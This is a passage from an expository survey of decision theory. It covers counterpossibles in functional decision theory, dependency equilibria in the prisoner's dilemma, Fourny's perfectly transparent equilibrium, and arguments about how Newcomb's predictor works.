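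The arrows are hard to interpret because they require the agent to suppose something impossible. If an agent's function returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so necessarily. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent must suppose that the same function returns "both" for the same input, which is as impossible as a sum having a different answer. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and criticizes their account in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In a passage quoted in *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, he observes that mathematicians suppose falsehoods in order to derive contradictions, and that anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work like that, two-boxing would lead to every outcome at once.

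Soares and Fallenstein ran into this problem when they tried to do without a graph. Their procedure searches for proofs that a given policy would lead to a given payoff, and picks the policy with the highest payoff it can prove. Suppose it evaluates a program that always outputs "low", where "high" would pay 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. The procedure can prove that the program never outputs "medium", and therefore that if the program outputs "medium", the payoff is 3. It may then recommend "medium". This mistake doesn't arise when the procedure evaluates its own choice, but Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right tool.

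Graphs avoid the explosion by limiting what a change affects, but someone still has to draw them. Soares and Fallenstein note that a detailed description of the world would contain molecules, not algorithms. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in another machine, perhaps written in an unfamiliar programming language, and work out how it is connected to algorithms that only approximate it.

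Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. People can also notice when someone is predicting them and think about how their choices bear on the prediction. These examples show that agents can reason this way before they know what they will choose, but not which of two conflicting graphs is correct.

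Kocurek follows CDT and rejects FDT's verdicts, but thinks the problem of counterpossibles is solvable. The phrase "the agent's algorithm" can refer to one particular function or to whichever function the agent uses. Similarly, if 7 wins a lottery, the winning number could have been even, although 7 itself couldn't have been. Most people don't know what algorithm they use, so they can sensibly consider what would happen if it were a different one, without supposing anything impossible. Kocurek thinks only unusual agents face the harder problem, such as an AI system that knows its own source code and is certain it would be running that code whatever the output.

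This reading works well for a predictor who examines the agent, because an agent with a different algorithm would have looked different to the predictor. Kocurek says that the reading still recommends one-boxing and smoking, but doesn't discuss the twin case. The reading seems to fail there, because if you had been running a different algorithm, your twin might still have been running the old one. For your twin's algorithm to change too, you would have to suppose that the shared source code was different, but CDT normally keeps the causes of a changed variable fixed.

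For the agents that do need counterpossibles, Kocurek points to several existing accounts, including some that add mathematical facts to causal graphs as nodes. An agent might also treat an impossible supposition as a change in what its words mean. None of these accounts yet specifies how probable a given counterpossible is. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which graphs lead to the highest payoffs in typical situations.

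MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by using updateless EDT as a substitute. It conditions on the rule instead of intervening on it, so it needs only observed correlations, and it gives the same advice as FDT in all three of their test problems. They think the two theories differ only in cases that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT may satisfy someone who only wants the advice, but a one-boxer who wants to keep CDT's formula would lose the intervention that distinguished CDT from EDT.

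*Pragmatic FDT* keeps the intervention but restricts the arrows. The agent starts with CDT's recommendation and looks for parts of the world that match its own decision process. It uses a match only if it can describe, test and gain from it. It uses familiar tests, such as comparing code or feeding two programs many inputs to try to make them disagree. If the agent finds nothing, it follows CDT.

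The post uses this approach to answer an objection from the philosopher Will MacAskill, who imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. MacAskill doubts there is a fact about whether the two calculators run the same algorithm. On the pragmatic view, the agent doesn't need to know whether they do, because it can exploit the match between them by translating one display into the other.

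These tests can provide good evidence that two processes give matching outputs for matching inputs, and they exclude cases where a lesion merely accompanies a choice. But each test changes an input and compares the outputs. None changes one process's output for a fixed input to see whether the other's output also changes. The step from "these two processes will match" to "my choice sets them both" is still an assumption, and two-boxers reject it.

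## Two agents whose choices depend on each other

If your choice sets your twin's, then by the same reasoning your twin's choice sets yours. An arrow in each direction would form a loop, which causal graphs don't allow.

The ban has a mathematical reason. A joint probability in a causal graph is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. Suppose that each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that each act matches the other with probability 0.9. With arrows in both directions, the product would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for each of the two matching pairs of acts and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for each of the two mismatched pairs. These add up to 1.64, but probabilities must add up to 1. Equations that run in both directions can also leave the outcome undetermined. If each twin does whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both solutions.

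One way to avoid the loop is to draw a separate graph for each player. Your graph has an arrow from your act to your twin's, and your twin's graph has the reverse. Both can fit the same joint probabilities, just as records of barometer readings and the weather fit an arrow in either direction. The two graphs contradict each other if they are read as descriptions of the physical world. They are compatible only if each describes the situation from one player's point of view, where the player's own act is open and everything else might depend on it.

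Another way is to put a shared node above both acts, such as the twins' common source code or a history that shaped both players. Everyone can then use the same graph, and it has no loops. But to find a reason to cooperate, a player has to evaluate changes to the shared node instead of changes to the act. If that node is an algorithm, the arrows from it represent logical causation.

Another approach leaves out the arrows and works with the joint probabilities of the acts. The players are in equilibrium if each one's act is best given what it indicates about the other's. Spohn calls this a dependency equilibrium and adds a common cause to explain how such probabilities could arise without a causal loop.

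### Spohn's entangled prisoners

Spohn was also worried about repeated games. If two rational players know they will play exactly 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, they will defect in the last round because they have no future cooperation to protect. They therefore have nothing to gain by cooperating in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from round 1. Spohn found this so implausible that he called it "an outright refutation of the underlying theory of rationality". The argument starts from the premise that defection is the only rational choice in a single game, so he set out to deny that premise.

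Spohn uses two players, Ann and Bob. In his graph, each has a decision node with an arrow to their own act. No arrow joins the acts, but a double arrow joins the decision nodes. Spohn says this isn't a causal loop, because a decision can take shape over a long period in which the players influence each other. If we split the decisions into stages, Ann's state of mind on Monday might affect Bob's on Tuesday, which affects Ann's on Wednesday. Every arrow then runs forward in time, and the earlier stages are common causes of both acts.

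In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus describe two criminals who have long committed crimes together. They have had many chances to form "entangled" beliefs, in which each treats their own choice as evidence about the other's. They need not give up these beliefs when the police put them in separate cells.

Ordinary prisoners may have no such history. Spohn accepts that one may draw the graph without the double arrow, and that both players should then defect. But he thinks that rational players can see their decisions as entangled even if they have never communicated, and that they should, because each can then expect a better result. This sounds like choosing one's beliefs for their benefits. Spohn raises that objection himself, in a dialogue with an imaginary critic, and replies that the players merely believe in their common rationality, from which the entanglement follows.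 But this belief leads the players to expect cooperation only if rationality requires cooperation, which is the point in dispute.

The critic also asks why a player shouldn't break the entanglement and defect. Spohn calls this "the hardest question of all". In the toxin puzzle, people who leave themselves room to reconsider lose the money, but a prisoner who breaks a commitment to cooperate seems to harm only the other prisoner. Spohn therefore makes the weaker claim that cooperation is one rational option in a single game. That would still be enough to stop the backward reasoning from round 100.

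### Dependency equilibrium

A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' acts. The probabilities represent what the players believe about each other, rather than coins they toss. Let a be any act that Ann performs with positive probability, let a′ be any alternative, and let b stand for Bob's act. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if

∑ P(b | a) × U(a, b) ≥ ∑ P(b | a′) × U(a′, b)

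and the same holds for Bob with the roles exchanged. Each side of the inequality is EDT's expected utility for one act.

For example, suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player cooperates half the time, and their acts match with probability 5/7. The expected payoff is 3 × 5/7 for cooperating and 5 × 2/7 + 1 × 5/7 for defecting. Both equal 15/7, or about 2.14, so at this threshold EDT gives neither player a reason to prefer one act to the other.

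The definition needs an addition to handle acts with probability zero. If both players are certain to cooperate, for example, probabilities conditional on Ann's defecting are undefined. Spohn solves this by approaching the equilibrium through a sequence of distributions in which all four outcomes have positive probability, and requiring the inequality to hold only in the limit.

To show that joint cooperation qualifies, let ε be a small number. Give joint defection the probability ε, give each mismatched outcome ε², and give joint cooperation the rest. To show that joint defection qualifies, give each mismatched outcome ε, give joint cooperation ε², and give joint defection the rest. With ε = 0.01, the figures are:

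| | Approaching joint cooperation | Approaching joint defection |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.9898 | 0.0001 |
| Only Ann cooperates | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Only Bob cooperates | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Both defect | 0.01 | 0.9799 |
| Value of cooperating | 2.9997 | 0.0297 |
| Value of defecting | 1.0396 | 1.0404 |

As ε shrinks to zero, the values in the middle column approach 3 and 1, and those in the right-hand column approach 0 and 1. Joint cooperation and joint defection are therefore both dependency equilibria.

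Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025), in *Elliptic curves in game theory*, state the result about cooperation for every prisoner's dilemma, but their proof contains a small error. It uses a sequence in which the second player is far more likely to defect alone than together with the first. This player's value for defecting therefore approaches the highest payoff in the game, not the payoff for joint defection as they write. The proof works if the two outcomes in which only one player defects have equal probabilities.

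The two equilibria depend on different beliefs about the act that nobody performs. Joint cooperation requires Ann to believe that, if she defected, Bob would cooperate with probability at most 1/2. Joint defection requires her to believe that, if she cooperated, Bob would cooperate with probability at most 1/3. The definition requires only that some suitable belief exists, even if nobody has good reason to hold it.

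For exact twins, these beliefs follow from the setup. Your twin cooperates with probability 1 given that you cooperate, and with probability 0 given that you defect. Joint defection is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma in general, but not when the players know they are copies, because each would then expect 3 from cooperating and only 1 from defecting.

### Nash and correlated equilibrium

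In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, the players' acts are independent, and neither player could do better by changing only their own act. Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, since each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

The game theorist Robert Aumann allowed for correlated acts in 1974. In his correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a pair of acts at random, using probabilities the players know, and tells each player only their own part. The players are in equilibrium if neither expects to gain by disobeying. Suppose the mediator tells Ann to cooperate, and Ann concludes that Bob will cooperate with probability x. Obeying is worth 3x and disobeying is worth 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x, which is always more. So the mediator can't get them to cooperate, and joint defection is again the only equilibrium.

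Aumann's condition looks almost identical to Spohn's:

Correlated: ∑ P(b | a) × U(a, b) ≥ ∑ P(b | a) × U(a′, b)

Dependency: ∑ P(b | a) × U(a, b) ≥ ∑ P(b | a′) × U(a′, b)

As Spohn and colleagues remark, the formulas differ by a single prime. In Aumann's version, Ann considers a different act but keeps the belief about Bob that she formed on hearing her instructions, whereas in Spohn's her belief about Bob changes with the act she considers. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is the same, with the predictor in Bob's place. Spohn and colleagues agree that dependency equilibria relate to EDT as Nash equilibria do to CDT, but they deny that using dependency equilibria requires accepting EDT, because a common cause can explain the correlation.

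Dependency can also leave both players worse off. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if they both choose "high", 1 each if they both choose "low", and nothing if their choices differ. Suppose each player is certain that the other's choice will be the opposite of their own. Then both acts are worth nothing to both players, and this too is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues suggest that further conditions on rational choice could exclude it, but they don't adopt any.

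### How many equilibria there are

A typical game has a finite number of Nash equilibria, whereas dependency equilibria come in continuous families. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, let u be the probability that each player cooperates, the same for both. For every u between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which:

P(other cooperates | you cooperate) = (1 + 3u) / (3 + u)

P(other cooperates | you defect) = 2u / (3 + u)

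Each player's expected payoff is 3(1 + 3u)/(3 + u). As u rises from 0 to 1, this payoff rises continuously from 1, the payoff for joint defection, to 3, the payoff for joint cooperation.

Equilibria can also be lopsided. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.2, only Ann cooperates with probability 0.4, and both defect with probability 0.4. Each of Ann's two acts then has an expected payoff of 1 for her, and each of Bob's has an expected payoff of 3 for him. Bob does much better because Ann cooperates 60% of the time and he cooperates only 20% of the time. Spohn and colleagues prove that no player's expected payoff in a dependency equilibrium can fall below what they could guarantee themselves, which is 1 here, so Ann could not do worse in any other dependency equilibrium of this game.

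They also prove that if an outcome is at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium, then that outcome is a dependency equilibrium too. This generalises a theorem in Spohn's earlier paper, also called *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), which covered two-player games and outcomes at least as good as a Nash equilibrium. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives a fuller version of Spohn's proof and extends it to games with several types of player. Spohn and colleagues' theorem shows that players with suitable beliefs could rationally reach a good outcome, but it gives them no grounds for holding those beliefs, so Spohn and colleagues are too optimistic in thinking that it removes the conflict between individual rationality and the common good.

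Mathematicians have studied the shape of these families. A distribution over four outcomes corresponds to a point in a tetrahedron whose corners are the outcomes. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in a third paper called *Dependency Equilibria*, draw the prisoner's dilemma in this way. One curve runs from the corner for joint cooperation to the corner for joint defection, and another contains the lopsided equilibria. In most games with two players and two acts each, the equilibria lie on a single elliptic curve, but in the prisoner's dilemma this curve splits in two. Larger games have many more equilibria. With three players and two acts each, they typically form a four-dimensional set. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies an intermediate kind of equilibrium, in which an undirected graph specifies which players' acts may depend on each other.

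Portakal and Windisch's picture also marks the two corners where one player cooperates and the other defects. These points satisfy the equations, but they aren't equilibria by Spohn's definition, since the cooperator gets 0 and could guarantee 1 by defecting. Portakal and Windisch's definition does include them, because it allows approximating numbers that aren't probabilities, such as negative ones.

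The treatment of unperformed acts also affects whether Nash equilibria are dependency equilibria. Under Spohn's definition they are, as Kidambi and colleagues prove for games with two players and two acts each. A stricter definition requires all of a player's acts, including unperformed ones, to have equal value in the limit, and some Nash equilibria don't meet it. In "Bach or Stravinsky", two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. When both go to Bach, the one who prefers Bach gets a payoff of 2 but could get at most 1 from going to Stravinsky, so the two acts can't have equal value.

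### How players could reach an equilibrium

Spohn and colleagues show that if all the players know the joint probabilities and know that everyone maximises conditional expected utility, those probabilities must form a dependency equilibrium. They call this proof trivial, and the proof doesn't explain how the players came to share the probabilities.

They therefore consider players who reach an equilibrium by gradual deliberation. Each player begins with rough beliefs about what everyone will do, moves some probability towards the acts with higher conditional expected utility, recalculates and repeats. If this process settles, it settles on a dependency equilibrium, but it isn't guaranteed to. It can also gradually remove the correlation between the acts, because it adjusts each player's probabilities separately.

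To preserve the correlation, they propose a rule that moves probability towards pairs of acts. As written, the rule ranks each outcome by its probability multiplied by its payoff, which isn't the same as conditional expected utility. The rule should leave probabilities unchanged at an equilibrium, but in the equilibrium where each player cooperates half the time, it would shift probability towards joint cooperation. It would also leave probabilities unchanged if one player always cooperated and the other always defected. Their theorem that the rule stops at exactly the dependency equilibria therefore needs correcting.

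Their most practical suggestion is that players could learn from experience by recording pairs of acts, instead of counting only how often the other player cooperates. A player whose record shows mostly matching acts would come to see their own cooperation as evidence that the other player cooperates too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies agents that learn in each other's presence, develops a related equilibrium concept and shows how to express every dependency equilibrium in terms of it. A causalist can accept the record and still ask whether a player should rely on it when choosing, because it shows correlations, not the effects of interventions.

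### Fourny's perfect prediction

A rival approach drops independence without using joint probabilities. It goes back to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued in 1983 that ideal reasoners facing the same problem must all reach the same answer. In a symmetric game, they need only compare the outcomes in which everyone acts alike, so they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter called this "superrationality". Spohn accepts the conclusion of a very similar argument but finds the argument too quick. Players who all defect also act alike, so the argument needs a theory of why rational players would cooperate. It is also hard to apply when the players' situations differ.

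Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends superrationality to games that aren't symmetric. Fourny assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly in every possible world. If Ann had acted differently, Bob would have foreseen that too, and both would still have been rational. To find the outcomes that are compatible with this assumption:

1. Find the worst payoff that each act could bring. The best of these is the payoff that the player can guarantee.
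2. Eliminate every outcome that gives any player less than their guarantee.
3. Work out the guarantees again, ignoring the eliminated outcomes, and repeat.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting but only 0 by cooperating. This eliminates the two outcomes where only one agent cooperates, because the cooperator gets 0, less than the guaranteed 1. In the outcomes that remain, each agent gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The guarantee rises to 3, which eliminates joint defection and leaves joint cooperation.

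The method doesn't depend on the players' being alike, as one of Fourny's asymmetric games shows. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The Nash equilibrium is F and C, which gives the row player 5 and the column player 6. The row player can guarantee 5 by choosing F, and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing C. Only three outcomes meet both guarantees: 6 and 8, 8 and 5, and 5 and 6. With only these outcomes left, D guarantees the row player 6 and A guarantees the column player 8. Only the outcome of D and A meets both new guarantees, and it gives both players more than the Nash equilibrium does.

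Fourny calls the surviving outcome the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. If no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, at most one outcome survives, and no other outcome is better than it for everyone. Fourny tried 12 million games with three acts per player. An outcome survived in about 9 million of them, and in the rest, none did.

A version of Bach or Stravinsky has none. Suppose each person gets 4 for hearing their favourite composer and 3 for hearing the other if they go to the same concert, but 2 and 1 respectively if they go to different concerts. The first two rounds eliminate the outcomes where they go to different concerts. Each person can then guarantee 4 by choosing their favourite. But at either concert one of them gets only 3, so the third round eliminates both remaining outcomes.

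Fourny presents the approach as an alternative to both CDT and EDT. Like CDT, it often relies on what would have happened if a player had acted differently, but it lets the prediction vary with the act. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it assigns the same values as EDT and also recommends one-boxing. These conditionals are backtracking, so two-boxers will want to know what makes them true of two people in separate rooms.

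That is easy to answer for the telepathic *Star Trek* aliens that Fourny begins with, or for programs that can read each other's code. For other players, Fourny says that believing in perfect prediction is enough to produce cooperation, even if the belief is false. This may explain why some people cooperate, but it doesn't show that they should, because someone who wrongly believes that an opponent can foresee their act may cooperate with a defector and get nothing.

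Dropping independence isn't enough to recommend cooperation either. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass assume that if one player had acted differently, the others would still have been rational, which is weaker than assuming correct predictions. On their theory, as Fourny describes it, players can rule out an act only if its best payoff is lower than another act's worst. Cooperating can bring 0 or 3 and defecting can bring 1 or 5, so neither act is ruled out.

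### The case for defecting

None of these proposals removes the dominance argument for defecting. Any shared history that has entangled the two of you is over by the time you act. Even in Spohn's graph, an intervention on your act leaves the other player's decision unchanged, so CDT as usually applied recommends defecting.

Neal adds that ordinary prisoner's dilemmas lack an important feature of Newcomb's problem. In Neal's example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged for a company to pay the other $1,000,000. Before the money goes out, each can replace the payment she authorised with $1,000 for herself. They won't meet again, and neither cares about the other.

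Suppose Alice thinks, before deciding, that Sue will cooperate with probability p, and that Alice's cooperation would raise this to p + δ while her defection would lower it to p − δ. EDT then recommends cooperating whenever δ exceeds 0.0005, which is equivalent to Lewis's threshold of 0.5005. Neal calculates that EDT would recommend cooperating unless Alice already knew as much about people like her as she would learn from watching about 1,000 of them, half of whom cooperated.

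Neal thinks that Alice should defect anyway, because she has no control over what Sue does. Unlike Newcomb's problem, her case doesn't involve a prediction about her in particular. Sue's choice is a sign of what Alice will do only because both belong to the same population of embezzlers, and it is just as good a sign of what any other member will do. Their choices are correlated because background factors, such as education, influence many people's choices. When Alice cooperates, she learns a little about how common cooperation is in this population, but she doesn't make it more common.

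Neal supports this by imagining a population of embezzlers who play in random pairs. Cooperators and defectors then meet cooperators equally often, so defectors end up $1,000 richer on average. Cooperators can end up richer only if people play within groups that differ in how often their members cooperate.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one in which 90% cooperate and one in which 10% do:

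| | Average for cooperators | Average for defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Group where 90% cooperate | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Group where 10% cooperate | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| Both groups together | $820,000 | $181,000 |

Cooperators get far more money overall because most of them belong to the more cooperative group. But within each group, defectors get $1,000 more, and Alice can't change her group by cooperating.

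Treating one's own choice as evidence of what similar people will do looks less attractive in an example about voting. A selfish voter who is both tolerant and conscientious supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people support the conservative. The voter takes their own decision to vote as evidence that other conscientious people will vote, but not as evidence about anyone else. Voting is then bad news for the liberal candidate, so EDT recommends staying at home. Neal finds this reason for staying at home bizarre. He suspects that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma appeals to us for moral reasons, which the puzzle excludes by making the players care only about their own money.

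These arguments are convincing for strangers who happen to resemble each other, but an exact copy is different. Your copy's choice matches yours in particular, rather than the choices of everyone in some population, and the match doesn't weaken as you learn more about how people generally behave. Neal quotes a related point from Ahmed: if two players deliberate in the same way, knowing their own beliefs and desires doesn't tell them what the other will do, because they find out where the deliberation leads only by deciding.

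The comparison within groups also can't be made for exact copies. If everyone plays against their own copy, each pair is in effect a group whose members always act alike, so no group contains a defector who does better than its cooperators. Cooperators get $1,000,000 and defectors get $1,000. A causalist can still say that you don't control which program you and your copy run, just as Alice doesn't control which group she belongs to. But the rate of cooperation in Alice's group doesn't depend on what she decides, whereas your program cooperates only if your own deliberation ends in cooperation.

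## How the predictor works and whether the arrow is justified

An exact copy matches your choice because it runs the same program as you. Newcomb's predictor is usually right too, but Nozick never specified how it makes its predictions. It might sort people by age and education, scan their brains or simulate their thoughts, and these methods don't all have the same causal graph.

### Whether the story fixes the graph

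Wolpert and Benford (2013), in *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because they are solving different problems. Benford had often discussed the puzzle with Newcomb. An earlier version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, records that Newcomb would have taken one box, since "why fight a God-like being?"

Let y be the player's choice and g the prediction. Their joint probability factorises in two ways:

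P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g | y)

P(y, g) = P(g) × P(y | g)

Wolpert and Benford attribute the upper formula to a one-boxer they call Fearful. Fearful thinks that the predictor's method fixes P(g | y), the accuracy of the predictions, and that the player controls only P(y). The player's expected payoff is then:

P(one box) × P(one foreseen | one box) × $1,000,000 + P(both) × [P(one foreseen | both) × $1,001,000 + P(both foreseen | both) × $1,000]

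With an accurate predictor, the player maximises this by setting P(one box) to 1. The lower formula belongs to a two-boxer called Realist, who thinks that the predictor controls P(g) and that the player is free to choose independently of it, so that P(y | g) equals P(y). The expected payoff becomes:

P(one box) × P(one foreseen) × $1,000,000 + P(both) × [P(one foreseen) × $1,001,000 + P(both foreseen) × $1,000]

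The player maximises this by setting P(both) to 1, whatever the predictor does.

Wolpert and Benford prove that the two sets of assumptions are incompatible. Suppose the predictor has accuracy α for both kinds of choice, and the player takes both boxes with probability z. The odds that the player takes both boxes rather than one are then:

αz / ((1 − α)(1 − z)) if the predictor foresaw both

(1 − α)z / (α(1 − z)) if the predictor foresaw one

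Realist requires these odds to be equal, so α must be exactly 1/2 unless the player is certain to make one of the choices, in which case the choice can't vary with the prediction. If the predictor is instead 99% accurate and the player takes one box a quarter of the time, the player takes one box in 97% of the games where the prediction was one box and in 0.3% of the others.

Li and Zenker (2021), in *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, accept this diagnosis but offer what they call a crucial correction to the proof. Their version relies on independence being symmetrical, so that if the prediction makes no difference to the probability of the choice, the choice makes no difference to the probability of the prediction. They say two-boxers assume that the choice is independent of the prediction, while one-boxers deny that the prediction is independent of the choice, because the predictor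 is accurate. Their version is shorter, but it leaves out the exception. If a player is certain to take one box and the predictor always foresees it, the predictor is perfectly accurate and the prediction is still independent of the choice.

Both proofs are about probabilities, but two-boxers don't need the choice and the prediction to be probabilistically independent. Neal objects that Realist's formula discards the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. A common cause can account for that skill, so a two-boxer can accept all of Fearful's probabilities and refuse to use them to compare acts, as Lewis did. Li and Zenker miss this option when they start from the premise that the choice is causally independent of the prediction and infer that it is also probabilistically independent.

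Wolpert and Benford consider it an advantage that their solution doesn't rely on any concept of causation. They note that their formulas would be the same if the "prediction" came after the choice and the predictor simply watched the player. But if the predictor watches the choice and then fills the box, the choice uncontroversially causes the contents. If the same formulas describe both that game and the original, they can't show whether the arrow belongs in the graph. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* concedes in a footnote that, in causal terms, Fearful's network makes the choice influence the prediction. Treating this as an ordinary game would require the player to move before the predictor, but in the story the predictor moves first.

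Wolpert and Benford also call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant. Their proof does work for any accuracy above 1/2, but Fearful's advice still depends on the accuracy.

*A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber, 2016) lets the player be unsure about the order of moves. A player who cares only about expected money takes one box if their confidence in the predictor exceeds a threshold, and both boxes otherwise. That confidence is measured by the probability they assign to the order of moves. This is reasonable for someone who doesn't know how the game works, but someone who does can look at the mechanism instead.

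### A predictor who uses statistics

Several philosophers have doubted that anyone could stage Newcomb's problem. Ahmed called it "science-fictional", and José Luis Bermúdez challenged its defenders to describe a case in full. Neal answers by describing a predictor who needs only present-day technology, a lot of money and a willingness to act unethically.

This predictor sorts people by ordinary facts. One of Neal's categories contains people who were born in North America, haven't taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Four yes-or-no facts like these give 16 categories. Some of these facts, such as whether someone has taken a philosophy course, might influence how people choose. Others, such as height, might only be correlated with something that does.

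The predictor then needs to know how often people in each category take one box. People may not do what they say they would, so the predictor recruits a sample and convinces them that they are playing the real game against a predictor of some stated accuracy. At this stage the claim is false, and the predictor might bribe people to pose as satisfied former players. If the data don't allow predictions that accurate, the predictor tries again with a new sample and a lower figure. Once the data support the stated accuracy, the real games can begin. Neal admits that there might be no figure above 0.5005 that the data would support, but thinks this is unlikely.

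Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor who predicts the majority choice in each person's category correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Neal wants the accuracy to be equal, so the predictor instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. This gives 77% accuracy for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

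Neal describes a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky that suggests such figures are realistic. After answering dozens of questions about prisoner's dilemmas, 40 people played a Newcomb game for small stakes. The experimenters told them that a program from MIT had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers from those answers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

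Your choice is evidence of the predictor's forecast only if you don't know too much about the prediction method. If you know your category and what the predictor foresees for it, you know how likely the million is before you choose, so your choice adds no evidence. If you don't know your category, your choice is still evidence. It can be evidence even if you do know your category, as long as you have little idea how people in it choose. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor's overall accuracy is 70% and the two categories contain 80% and 20% of the population. If you start with no opinion about how either category chooses, you should think the predictor is right about you with a probability of 72% if you are in the larger category and 63% if you are in the smaller. Both figures are far above the 50.05% needed for EDT to recommend taking one box.

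Neal would take both. The prediction depends on your category and on what other people did in the past. Background factors may have influenced both those people and you, but no arrow runs from your act to the prediction. The payoffs from the 77% example show what this means for the players:

| | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
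| Smaller category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

As with Neal's embezzlers, one-boxers are richer overall only because most of them belong to the favoured category.

Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem removes the categories. The predictor makes one prediction for everybody and puts $1 million in everyone's opaque box if most of the population would take one box. Players learn only that the proportion of one-boxers is, for example, either 80% or 20%. If you think the two are equally likely and regard yourself as typical, taking one box makes you 80% sure that one-boxers are the majority and that the million is there. EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. But either everyone's opaque box contains the million or nobody's does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and one-boxers can't defend their choice by saying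 that they end up richer.

This is a convincing case against one-boxing, because the predictor may never have examined you. Neal then argues that the version with categories differs only in having more causal connections for players to imagine. In one story, the players live in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and favourite books. The predictor is somehow 80% accurate, perhaps by using library records or bowling scores. You don't know which of these differences matter. But Neal thinks taking both boxes is better whatever the links are between your choice and the prediction, so you don't need to know them.

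Ahmed rejects this step in his response to John Pollock, who imagined a predictor that forecasts people's choices from a gene that influences them. Pollock argued that you would take both boxes after a genetic test, whatever the result, so you should also take both without the test. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem. Before the test, your act is a symptom of what is in the box, but afterwards it no longer is, so different acts can be rational at the two times.

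Neal suspects that followers of EDT would waste money on such a test and then take both boxes anyway, as in the case of the smoking lesion. But a follower of EDT should refuse the test even if it's free, and would pay up to $299,000 to avoid it. If each version of the gene is equally common and the predictor is 80% accurate, an untested one-boxer expects $800,000, while someone who takes the test and then both boxes expects $501,000, less the price of the test. (Similarly, a follower of EDT who could abstain from smoking and expect good health wouldn't want to be tested for the lesion.) Paying that much to avoid learning a fact that nobody can change is at least as embarrassing for EDT as wasting a small fee.

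One-boxers might answer that 80% accuracy is too low to represent the original puzzle. Nozick thought the predictor had to be almost certain to be right, and that at 60% everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this, and philosophers often set the accuracy at 90%. An evidentialist can't give this answer, because EDT recommends one-boxing even at 51%.

### How much more the predictor knows

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, calculates how the case for one-boxing changes as the predictor gathers more data. Hoang separates the part of a player that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions, so the player, Alice, can be unsure what she will do. She assigns probability p to taking one box. The predictor starts with the same beliefs and has all of Alice's evidence, possibly more. It uses this to calculate a probability ω that Alice will take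 one box, then tosses a biased coin that puts the million in the box with probability ω.

Alice doesn't know ω. Her average expectation of it is p, because if she expected the extra evidence to raise or lower the probability on balance, she would already have changed her own. Let σ² be the variance of ω as Alice sees it, which measures how much the extra evidence might move the predictor. Hoang proves that:

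P(million | one box) = p + σ²/p

P(million | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference between them is σ²/(p(1 − p)). Alice prefers one box if this is at least 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes.

Suppose p is 0.5. If the predictor has no extra evidence, σ² is zero and Alice takes both boxes. If the extra evidence will move the predictor's probability to either 49% or 51%, the difference is 0.0004 and she still takes both. If it will move the probability to either 40% or 60%, the difference is 0.04 and she takes one. The recommendation changes when the evidence moves the probability by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. As the predictor gets close to knowing everything, the difference approaches 1.

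The result depends on the predictor having all of Alice's evidence. Hoang expects the same general pattern when Alice and the predictor each know things the other doesn't, but has no proof. If Alice has all the predictor's evidence, and the predictor fills the box whenever ω is at least 1/2, she can work out what is inside and should take both boxes.

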